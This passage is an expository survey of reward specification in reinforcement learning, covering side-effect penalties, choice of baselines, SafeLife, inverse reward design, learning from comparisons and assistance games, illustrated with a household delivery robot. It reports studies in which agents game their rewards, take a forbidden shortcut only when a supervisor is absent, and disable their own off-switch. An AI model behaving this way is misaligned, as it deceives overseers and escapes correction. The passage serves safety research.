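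Robot designers sometimes add a safeguard that replaces a dangerous action with a safe one. Several dangerous actions may then have the same effect, so the learner cannot tell them apart. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the safeguard intervenes, often the squared distance between the proposed and the safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) points out that this changes the optimisation goal, so a return that includes the penalty no longer measures only the original task. The same is true when trainers subtract points for negative items on a scoring list or for flags from a monitoring model, as in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

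### Scoring harms that the agent cannot see

To study harms that the reward omits, researchers need tasks in which they know about the harm and the agent does not. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grid environments for eight safety problems. In each environment, the agent receives a reward but never sees the performance function, which expresses what the designers want.

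In the side-effects environment, a box stands between the agent and the goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step costs 1. The performance function is this reward minus a penalty of 5 if the box ends up against a wall or 10 if it ends up in a corner. The direct path pushes the box into a corner, while a detour pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the direct path scores 45 on the reward and 35 on the performance function, and the detour scores 43 on both. The direct path therefore has a regret of 0 on the reward and 8 on the performance function.

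Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to earn high rewards but scored poorly on the performance function in this environment and three others. In one of those, the agent loses 30 points of reward for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. The performance function subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. Both algorithms took the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

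The performance function measures both safety and success at the task. An agent that bumps into a wall for all 100 steps of the box environment harms nothing but scores −100, while one that wedges the box in the corner scores 35. Leike and colleagues accepted this so they could treat the function as the full statement of what people want.

Nearly nine years later, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents on the same problems. In the box environment, they averaged 32.32 on the reward and 22.82 on the hidden score. If the original penalties were still in force, this gap of 9.5 means the box ended in a corner in at least nine attempts out of ten. In the environment where the supervisor is sometimes absent, they averaged 25.80 on the reward and 12.30 on the hidden score. However, when the agents could disable their own off-switch, they mostly did not. Their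 hidden score was 41.27, close to the 42 for the safe route, and their visible reward was only −1.64 because interruptions lowered it so much.

### Penalising change in general

A designer who knew about the box could penalise it by name. To cover harms that nobody has named, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that needs no list. A strict rule against irreversible changes would be too rigid, they argued, because a robot cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. They preferred a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh:

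r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Defining d as the difficulty of returning to the baseline fails in the box example, because the agent cannot fully restore the starting position after either push. If it pushes the box sideways, it can push the box back, but it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both paths therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

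Relative reachability instead counts how many options the agent has lost. Let R(x; y) be the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting from state x to state y, where N is the number of steps this takes. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With |S| the number of states, the deviation is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

This penalty averages the loss of reachability over all states x, and gains for some states do not offset losses for others. Once the box is in a corner, every state with the box elsewhere is unreachable, so pushing it there now brings a larger penalty than pushing it sideways.

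Suppose the delivery robot's house has 20 squares and a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes 40 states. With γ = 1, R measures only whether the robot can reach a state at all. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 40 states. Once the vase breaks, it can reach only the 20 states with a broken vase, so d = 20/40 = 0.5. If the robot is penalized for this once, any β above 4 makes the penalty larger than the 2 points that route A saves, and the robot takes route B although nobody mentioned the vase. But walking past the bedroom leaves every state reachable, so the penalty for the noise is zero and no value of β will make the robot switch from B to C.

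### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline turned out to matter at least as much as the measure of deviation. Researchers have mainly used three baselines, and each can lead to a different kind of bad behaviour.

| Baseline | Compares the present with | Bad behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Interference: preventing changes that others make |
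| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: undoing its own success |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | Neglect: ignoring harm that it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrated interference with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. To illustrate offsetting, they put a vase on the belt and rewarded the agent for saving it. The vase would have fallen and broken if the agent had never acted, so every further moment with a whole vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore saves the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

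They tested combinations of baseline and measure with a simple Q-learning agent and 20 seeds, scaling the hidden performance so that the wanted behaviour scored 1 and the unwanted behaviour 0. In the restaurant, the agent scored 0.8 with no penalty and 0 with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline. On the vase belt, it scored 0.98 with no penalty and 0 with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline. A poorly chosen baseline was therefore worse than no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in both environments and on the box.

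The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing for some time from both the state after the action and the state after inaction, then compare the results. Even then, doing nothing may be a poor standard. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of an agent driving a car, whose least disruptive choice by this measure may be to take its hands off the wheel.

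### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, started from the expectation that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. A correction is of little use if the agent has already broken the equipment that the corrected reward requires. They therefore penalised changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other, auxiliary rewards. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the return it could still get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the agent trains on

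R(s, a) − β · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The baseline is stepwise inaction, which Turner and colleagues introduced. The denominator keeps the size of the penalty comparable across situations. Unlike relative reachability, the formula penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

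Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random and tested the method on five gridworlds, each with one possible harm. An agent scored 1 for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the harm, but it could not see the deduction. The full method, which planned ahead with a perfect model of the environment, gave the best outcome in all five. In variants of the method, the agent blocked a pallet it should have left alone when the baseline was the starting state, put a rescued vase back on the belt when the baseline was inaction, and disabled its off-switch when only losses were penalized. A version of relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the vase and off-switch tests, but they expected it to pass all five with their own baseline and absolute differences. The method's success therefore seems to depend more on these two choices than on the auxiliary rewards.

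In the crate test, five random auxiliary rewards were enough, possibly because breaking things or wedging them in corners interferes with so many goals that even a few chosen at random will include some it affects.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reached a similar rule from the assumption that the agent will get another, unknown task in the same world. They add a bonus

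r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ for the N steps that the agent would need to reach the goal of that task. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before it. An agent that breaks the vase loses the bonus for every future task that involves a whole vase.

On its own, this bonus brings back the incentive to interfere, since a meal that a diner has eaten is no use for future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a hypothetical reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start, and they count a future task only once both agents have reached its goal. When nothing depends on chance, this replaces Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), where s′ is the reference agent's state. The agent then gains nothing by preserving options that would have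 disappeared anyway. They proved that in this deterministic case no policy earns more of the bonus than the baseline policy does, and that the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

They now argued against the stepwise baseline they had favoured in 2018. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and an open door lets the wind knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for opening the door, which it cannot avoid. Once the door is open, a broken vase becomes the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. A baseline that runs from the start gives the agent a reason, because the vase would have stayed whole if the agent had never acted. However, this baseline makes offsetting possible again. They suggested preventing it through the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment that a rescued vase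 stays whole.

In the restaurant, the agent interfered in every attempt when the bonus had no baseline, and in none when it had one. In the box task and a puzzle with two boxes, the bonus removed all side effects, while a bonus for reversibility removed none. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation left an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus.

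### SafeLife

The gridworlds had a few dozen states and usually one possible harm each. SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, has far more states and possible harms. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. The reward does not depend on the green patterns nearby, many of which are fragile.

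To score side effects, the program runs the world for 1,000 steps after an attempt and compares the average layout of the cells with that of a copy in which the agent never acted. The score measures how much green would have to move, and how far, to turn one layout into the other. A perfect score is zero. Wainwright and Eckersley used this measure only for testing, on 100 fixed levels of each type. They argued that an agent trained on it would learn their test criteria without solving the general problem.

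Training used a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In static levels, a moderate penalty weight reduced harm to the green patterns, but agents did somewhat worse at the task. With larger weights, agents tended to do nothing. In levels with spawners, objects that keep producing new yellow cells at random, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners and made the agents more disruptive to the yellow patterns.

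In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, which a small network derived from random exploration. They compared it with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, trained without a penalty. For most tasks they used four sets of eight levels, with five seeds per set.

| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
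|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static and easy | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Create patterns, static with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns, static and easy | About 75% | Similar |

These are large reductions for a method that had no information about green cells, but Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same levels used for training. They tuned the settings only on the first task in the table, which shows the largest reduction, though the tasks also differ in other ways. In another test on that task, side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels but stayed below PPO's, even when every attempt took place on a new level.

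It is also unclear why the method works. If it protects the unknown true objective by protecting many others, more auxiliary rewards should help, as they did in the 2019 gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one. Turner and colleagues suspect that the values of different rewards rise and fall together, so that one can stand in for many. They also suggest that the penalty may have acted as a shaping reward, which would explain the faster learning but not the theory's success. Agents trained with the simple penalty for departing from the starting state caused less harm than agents trained with their method in two of the static tasks, but they earned less reward, and usually none when there were spawners.

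### Recent versions

Later work has kept the basic design and changed its parts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline with values that the agent estimates in imagined situations. It penalises only negative effects, although agents penalised that way failed the off-switch test in 2019.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight during use instead of fixing it in advance. It does this with a conformal method, which changes a setting according to past errors. The method gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, and this guarantee is valid for a finite number of trials. This combines the general penalty with a limit, because people choose an acceptable rate and the method finds the weight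 needed to meet it. The guarantee does not cover harms that nobody notices, because someone must recognise an undesirable outcome after it has happened.

### When a penalty stops being evidence

Leike and colleagues wrote that an agent trained by "peeking" at the performance function would not count as progress. The same applies to training on any measure of harm. Suppose a household thinks a new robot is equally likely to be careful, and never break anything, or careless, and break the vase on 80% of its first trips. If the vase played no part in training and survives the first trip, the odds that the robot is careful rise from 1:1 to 5:1, because a careful robot is five times as likely to leave it intact. If training penalised breaking the vase heavily enough, both kinds of robot will avoid it, so its survival leaves the odds at 1:1.

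A penalised measure can still reveal a failure. If the robot breaks the vase despite the penalty, training has not worked even on the harm that the household listed. But a low count is no longer much evidence of how the robot treats the lamps, the cat or the sleeper.

A hidden performance score can become a less independent test even if it never enters the reward. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight β and kept the one with the best hidden performance. Those results show that a suitable weight exists, but they don't show that a designer without the hidden score would find it. In 2020 they chose the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. This required only the visible reward, so the low harm counts are stronger evidence. A danger signal, such as a one-bit warning whenever the agent incurs a hidden penalty, also reveals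 part of the performance function to the agent. Its later score in the same environment then shows mainly that it learned from the warnings.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trained agents with SafeLife's step-by-step side-effect signal and reported the end-of-attempt measure on levels not used in training. Testing on new levels can expose an agent that has memorised where the fragile patterns are, but it cannot show whether an agent that has learned to avoid one kind of damage will avoid another. To find that out, the designers would have to leave a whole type of harm out of the training signal and count it only in the test.

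## Inferring the objective from stated rewards and comparisons

A robot can treat its reward as evidence of what people want instead of a full statement of it. If the household wrote a rule about speed that doesn't mention vases, the robot can consider whether nobody minds a broken vase or whether there were no vases around when the household wrote the rule. Researchers have applied similar reasoning to other evidence, especially people's choices between two examples of behaviour.

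### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually have particular situations in mind when they write a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward that produces better behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the intended environment.

Let r̃ be the written reward, M̃ the environment it was meant for, and r a candidate for the true reward. A robot that optimises r̃ in M̃ behaves in some way, and V(r, r̃) is the average return of that behaviour as measured by r. The probability that a designer who wants r writes r̃ is then

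P(r̃ | r, M̃) = exp(β V(r, r̃)) / Σ exp(β V(r, r′)),

where the sum covers every reward r′ that the designer could have written. The number β expresses the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks at random, and at a very high β the designer almost always picks the best reward available. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(r | r̃, M̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r, M̃) · P(r).

In words, the probability that r is the true reward is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that a designer who wanted r would write r̃ for that environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates for r need not come from the same list as the rewards the designer could have written.

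Suppose the household wrote Version 1 (10 for a delivery, minus 1 per step) in its previous home, which had the same three routes but no vases. The robot thinks it equally likely that the household loses 5 points or nothing when a vase breaks. It also assumes the household could have written either Version 1 or Version 2, which includes the vase penalty. In the old home both versions send the robot along route A, so the household was equally likely to write either one, whether or not it minds about vases. The robot therefore learns nothing about vases from the choice of Version 1, and the odds stay even.

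In the new home, route A is worth 6 points if the vase doesn't matter and 1 if it does, or 3.5 on average. Route B is worth 4 either way and route C is worth 2. The robot takes route B, although its written reward is still highest for route A.

The result would be different if the household had written Version 1 in the new home, with the vase in view. There, Version 1 leads to route A and Version 2 to route B. With β = 1, a household that cares about the vase would write Version 1 with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁴), or about 5%. A household that doesn't care would write it with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or about 88%. The chance that the vase matters falls from 50% to about 5%, and the robot takes route A.

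The even odds come from the robot's prior beliefs, not the reward. Route B has the higher average only if the chance that the vase matters is above 40%, so a robot that started at 30% would break the vase. A robot can use inverse reward design to identify what its reward leaves uncertain, but someone still has to supply reasonable prior beliefs about those uncertainties.

### Acting on what remains uncertain

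Averaging over the possible rewards shows a weakness when the robot is also unsure about the noise by the bedroom. Suppose the old home had no bedroom on the way either, and the robot thinks there is an even chance, independent of the vase, that noise carries a 3-point penalty.

| Route | Neither matters | Only the vase | Only the noise | Both matter | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
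| A | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average now goes back to route A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with a single average reward, which throws away information about the robot's uncertainty. Their robot instead chose the path with the best worst case, which in this example is route C.

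"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a gridworld where a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer would want the robot to avoid but forgot to mention. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning mostly avoided it. The combination also worked when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square, but it worked much less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

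Worst-case planning needs a common zero point for the rewards it compares. For the robot that is unsure only about the vase, the worst cases for routes A, B and C are 1, 4 and 2, so it chooses B. Adding 5 points to every route under the reward in which the vase matters gives 6, 9 and 7. That reward still favours B, but the worst cases become 6, 4 and 2, so the robot chooses A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to pick a reference behaviour and set its value to zero under every candidate reward. The average behaviour from the training environment worked best in their tests, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

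This caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The method also depends on having something close to the true reward among its candidates, and it treats the designer's mistakes as random. But designers also make systematic mistakes, such as rating each state by how good it seems, a habit Booth and colleagues observed. A robot that assumed random mistakes could be very confident in the wrong conclusion it drew from such a reward.

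### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour even if they can't write a reward for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this to train policies without a written reward. A person watches two video clips of the system's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and says which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the policy trains on the model's rewards. The three steps run at the same time, so people judge new behaviour and the reward model keeps learning as the policy changes.

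The reward model assigns a number to each step, and these add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. If two clips have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. If one clip's reward is higher by 2, its predicted chance is 88%, and a difference of 3 raises this to 95%. If the household's true reward were Version 1, the household would prefer route A to route B about 88% of the time.

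The formula implies that people almost never make a mistake when the difference is very large. Christiano and colleagues didn't believe this, so they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. With this correction, a difference of 2 gives a prediction of 84% instead of 88%.

Christiano and colleagues trained policies from comparisons in eight simulated robotics tasks and measured them on the real reward, which the policies never saw during training. With 700 comparisons, they nearly matched policies trained on the real reward. Human answers were usually slightly less useful than simulated answers that followed the real reward exactly. With 1,400 simulated answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the real reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, as a shaping reward does. Christiano and colleagues also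 taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. This task had no real reward, so they judged the result by watching it.

### The missing zero point

Only the difference R₁ − R₂ appears in the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding a constant c to both totals gives

exp(R₁ + c) / (exp(R₁ + c) + exp(R₂ + c)),

and the factor exp(c) cancels from the top and bottom. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step's reward adds the same amount to both totals, so no prediction changes. The comparisons therefore can't show what the constant should be. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread.

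Suppose one reward model gives routes A, B and C totals of 6, 4 and 2, and another, trained separately, gives them 106, 104 and 102. The two models predict the same human preferences. A robot that scores 102 on the second model is no better than a robot that scores 2 on the first, because both took route C. To find out which of two robots people would prefer, an engineer has to score both with the same model or ask people to compare them.

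The sizes of reward differences are also hard to compare across models. If one group of people chooses A over B 88% of the time, the model learns a difference of 2. If another group prefers A just as strongly but answers more carelessly, choosing it only 73% of the time, the model learns a difference of 1. The learned difference has halved, although the household would gain just as much from the better route.

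When attempts have different lengths, the constant can change what the robot learns to do. Suppose a reward model learns Version 1 from clips of equal length, but adds 2 points to every step. The totals for complete deliveries become 14, 16 and 18, so the robot prefers the longest route. It would earn even more points by wandering around the house forever. Comparing complete deliveries would reveal the error, because the routes have different numbers of steps and the constant no longer cancels. Christiano and colleagues gave all their tasks a fixed length for a different reason, which was that the moment an attempt ends can reveal information about the task.

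### Why several rewards remain possible

Demonstrations leave the reward even more uncertain than comparisons do. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, but several rewards can explain the same behaviour (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

Suppose the robot watches a parent carry a parcel along route C. It has been given the reward of 10 points for a delivery and the penalty of 1 point per step, but not the penalty v for breaking the vase or the penalty n for the noise. Route C returns 2, route A returns 6 − v and route B returns 4 − n. If the parent chose the best route, then v is at least 4 and n is at least 2. The penalties in Version 3 (v = 5 and n = 3) fit this, but so do v = 50 and n = 30. Watching the parent repeat the trip wouldn't help the robot determine which pair is correct.

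Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of several kinds. One of their results is that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. Someone who always ranks route C above B and B above A could value C, B and A at 5, 4 and 1 or at 10, 4 and 1. If C is blocked on half of all trips and the robot has to use A instead, setting out for C is worth 3 points on average under the first set of values and 5.5 under the second, so the robot should choose B in the first case and C in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people's mistakes distinguish the two sets of values, because people would prefer C to B 73% of the time under the first and almost always under the second. This only works if people really make mistakes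 in the way the model describes.

The remaining uncertainty is often harmless. The robot takes route C whenever the penalties are above 4 for the vase and 2 for the noise, so it doesn't need the exact values while the house stays the same. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the kinds of data they studied determine the best policy in a fixed environment.

This is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the learned reward as a performance measure. Both rewards correctly put route C first, but a robot on route A scores 1 with penalties of 5 and 3, and −44 with penalties of 50 and 30. Like Subramani and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues see a case for preserving the whole ranking of policies.

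The uncertainty also matters when the environment changes. If somebody locks the door on route C, the robot should take B if v is more than n + 2, and A if it is less. The robot can't learn which from the parent's trips along route C. Skalse and colleagues proved a much stronger result for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. Wherever the effects of actions differ between the old and new environments, many kinds of data place essentially no limit on the learned reward in the new one. The researchers suggest collecting data in several environments. For example, watching which way the parent goes when the door is locked would show whether v is more or less than n + 2.

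### Choosing what to ask

A robot that can ask people to compare two routes doesn't have to wait for a change such as a locked door to learn more about the objective. Each answer rules out some combinations of penalties, or at least makes them less likely, and the robot can choose the questions that narrow the possibilities fastest.

The robot that thinks the penalty for breaking the vase is equally likely to be 5 points or zero would learn nothing by asking the household to choose between B and C. Neither route breaks the vase, so the predicted answer is the same whichever penalty is correct. Asking about A and B is much more informative. If the household chooses B, the probability that the vase matters rises from 50% to 89%, and if it chooses A, the probability falls to 5%. On average, this question removes about 0.6 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

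A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) therefore let people move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one option. They proved that, if people answer without error, slider answers never lead to a larger worst-case error than plain choices on the same questions. Their two user studies suggested that the slider also helps in practice.

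Christiano and colleagues chose questions on which several separately trained reward models disagreed most. Disagreement was only a rough measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing questions this way did worse than choosing them at random. The measure is especially misleading when all the models have learned the same mistake, because they then agree. If someone teaches a robot by demonstration but pays no attention to a vase, the robot may wrongly become confident that vases don't matter and see no need to ask.

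In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot starts from demonstrations and a list of features, such as its distance from a laptop or a person. An earlier method sorts these into features that the teacher handled consistently, relevant features that the teacher neglected, and irrelevant features. The robot keeps what it learned about the consistent features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the most informative questions as usual. Most of these questions concern the neglected features, because most of the robot's uncertainty is now about them. The robot can also tell the teacher which features it is unsure about.

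Merker and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks in which a robot arm moved a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. The robot started with one or two neglected features, in 20 combinations. They measured the true reward of the movements that the robot's learned reward ranked highest. On average, the new method beat standard active learning by 13.0% after 5 questions and by 11.3% after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove task.

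In a study, 12 people each answered 10 questions per task, with and without the corrected starting beliefs and with and without explanations. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. The explanations did not significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly.

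The user study tested how well the robot asks questions, but not whether it can identify which features to ask about. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features and told participants which four objectives to pursue. In the simulations, where the robot had to identify the neglected features itself, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature that the teacher had handled well. The robot would never ask about a feature missing from the original list, such as noise by the bedroom.

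The explanations also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's results improved at first and then declined as it asked more questions. The simulated person considered only the neglected feature when answering, so the robot learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. One participant similarly wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature. If the household considers only the vase, it can tell the robot that it prefers whole vases, but not how many extra steps a whole vase is worth.

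### A robot that stays uncertain

In the methods described so far, the robot learns about the objective before it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines learning and acting in what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot share the same reward, which only the human knows. The robot therefore always aims to maximize the human's reward, but its estimate of that reward changes.

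Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the robot only watches and that the human acts as if no one were learning from them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the assistance game drops both assumptions, so the robot can ask or experiment and the human can act to teach. A parent might walk an unnecessarily wide circle around the vase, and a robot that expects to be taught would infer that the vase matters. The exact solution is usually too hard to compute, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives one for a class of problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

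In this framework, a question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the robot's decision is greater than the burden of asking. Without asking, the robot that is unsure about the vase takes route B and earns 4 points. If it asks the household to choose between A and B, there is a 46% chance that the household chooses A, in which case the robot takes A and earns about 5.7 points on average. Otherwise it takes B and earns 4. Asking raises the robot's average to about 4.8 points, so the question is worth asking if the burden on the household is less than 0.8 points.

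The question that most reduces a robot's uncertainty may not improve its decisions. If the robot knows that the vase carries a penalty of either 5 or 50 points, finding out which could remove one bit of uncertainty, but the robot would avoid the vase in either case. Still, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) found that making a robot more uncertain than necessary reduces the value of the outcome.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant built on this principle. The assistant lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights each one. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how well it could act after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is higher than its estimate for acting at once.

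In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked questions, but only when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it roughly matched that assistant while asking one eleventh as many questions.

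In a separate test on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let some simulated users correct a wrong answer. The new assistant then asked for less clarification in total, because acting and waiting for a correction had become an easy way to learn. This would suit a household that wants to change its robot's route for next time, but a correction cannot undo damage such as a broken vase.

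### When the model of the person is wrong

In an assistance game, the robot learns what people want from their words and actions, so it needs a model of how these relate to what they want. If the model is wrong, asking can do more harm than good. Suppose the household minds about the vase, but whoever answers the robot's questions always names the shorter route, A, without thinking about what stands along it. The robot asks about A and B, hears "A", and concludes that the vase has only a 5% chance of mattering. It then takes route A, worth 1 point to the household, when without asking it would have taken route B, worth 4. Asking again makes the robot's estimate worse, because a second identical answer lowers it to 0.3%.

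Allowing for random errors does not solve this. If the robot assumes, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people answer at random 10% of the time, two identical answers still lower the chance to about 1%. The robot treats the answers as independent evidence, but both come from the same habit.

The usual reply is that the robot should be uncertain about the person as well as the reward. Suppose it starts with even odds that the person always names the shorter route. One answer of "A" then lowers the chance that the vase matters only as far as 36%, and a second identical answer leaves it there. The robot would still narrowly prefer route A, but it would have good reason to check another way, such as by asking directly about the vase. A reliable answer would be worth about 1.1 points, compared with 0.15 for the robot that trusted the first answer.

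Some evidence suggests that an imperfect model of the user can be good enough. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their assistant a different model of the user from the one that produced the answers, and they report that the assistant also coped with an inaccurate model. But a language model played the user in these tests, and they call trying the method with real people an important next step.

A weaker assumption about people may also be enough if the robot needs to learn less. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied a person who is still finding out what works, such as someone trying different kinds of film. They assumed only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can reliably recover the full reward.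 This robot could learn to take the right route, but not how much worse the other routes are.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises an objection that better models of human error don't answer. Being unsure which reward a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. The family that refuses to say how many steps a grandmother's vase is worth may never have settled on a number. A robot that keeps asking until it gets an answer could create a preference and then treat it as one the family already had.

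## Checking a reward function before training on it

To catch a faulty reward before a long training run, designers can test it on comparisons kept out of its training data, check whether it ranks whole attempts as people do, measure its distance from a reward they already trust, or train an agent on it briefly and watch the result. A reward can pass any of these tests and still produce bad behavior, such as a delivery robot driving through a vase in its path.

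### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Engineers usually check a reward model by counting how many held-out human comparisons it predicts correctly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this test guarantees accuracy only on behaviour like that in the test data. Training a policy on the reward changes the policy's behaviour, and the reward may be wrong about the new behaviour.

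Suppose a reward model is trained on 100 past deliveries by careful couriers, only one of whom took route A. Suppose also that Version 3 is the true reward, so routes A, B and C are worth 1, 1 and 2 points. The model scores B and C correctly but gives A 6 points, because its data contained almost nothing about the vase. Its average error over the 100 deliveries is only 0.05 points. It also gets at least 98% of comparisons between random pairs of these deliveries right, because only about 2% of the pairs include route A. A robot trained on this model then takes route A every time. The model's error is now 5 points on every trip, and the robot's regret is 1, the highest possible among the three routes.

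If a behaviour makes up a fraction p of the data, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on that behaviour. The robot is sure to avoid route A only if the model overrates it by less than 1 point. If route A makes up 1% of the data, an average error below 0.01 guarantees this. If it appears in one delivery out of 10,000, the average error must be below 0.0001, and if no courier ever took route A, even an average error of zero guarantees nothing about it. A low enough average error does protect against regret, but the threshold depends on the rarest behaviour that training could make common.

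### Agreement with people's rankings

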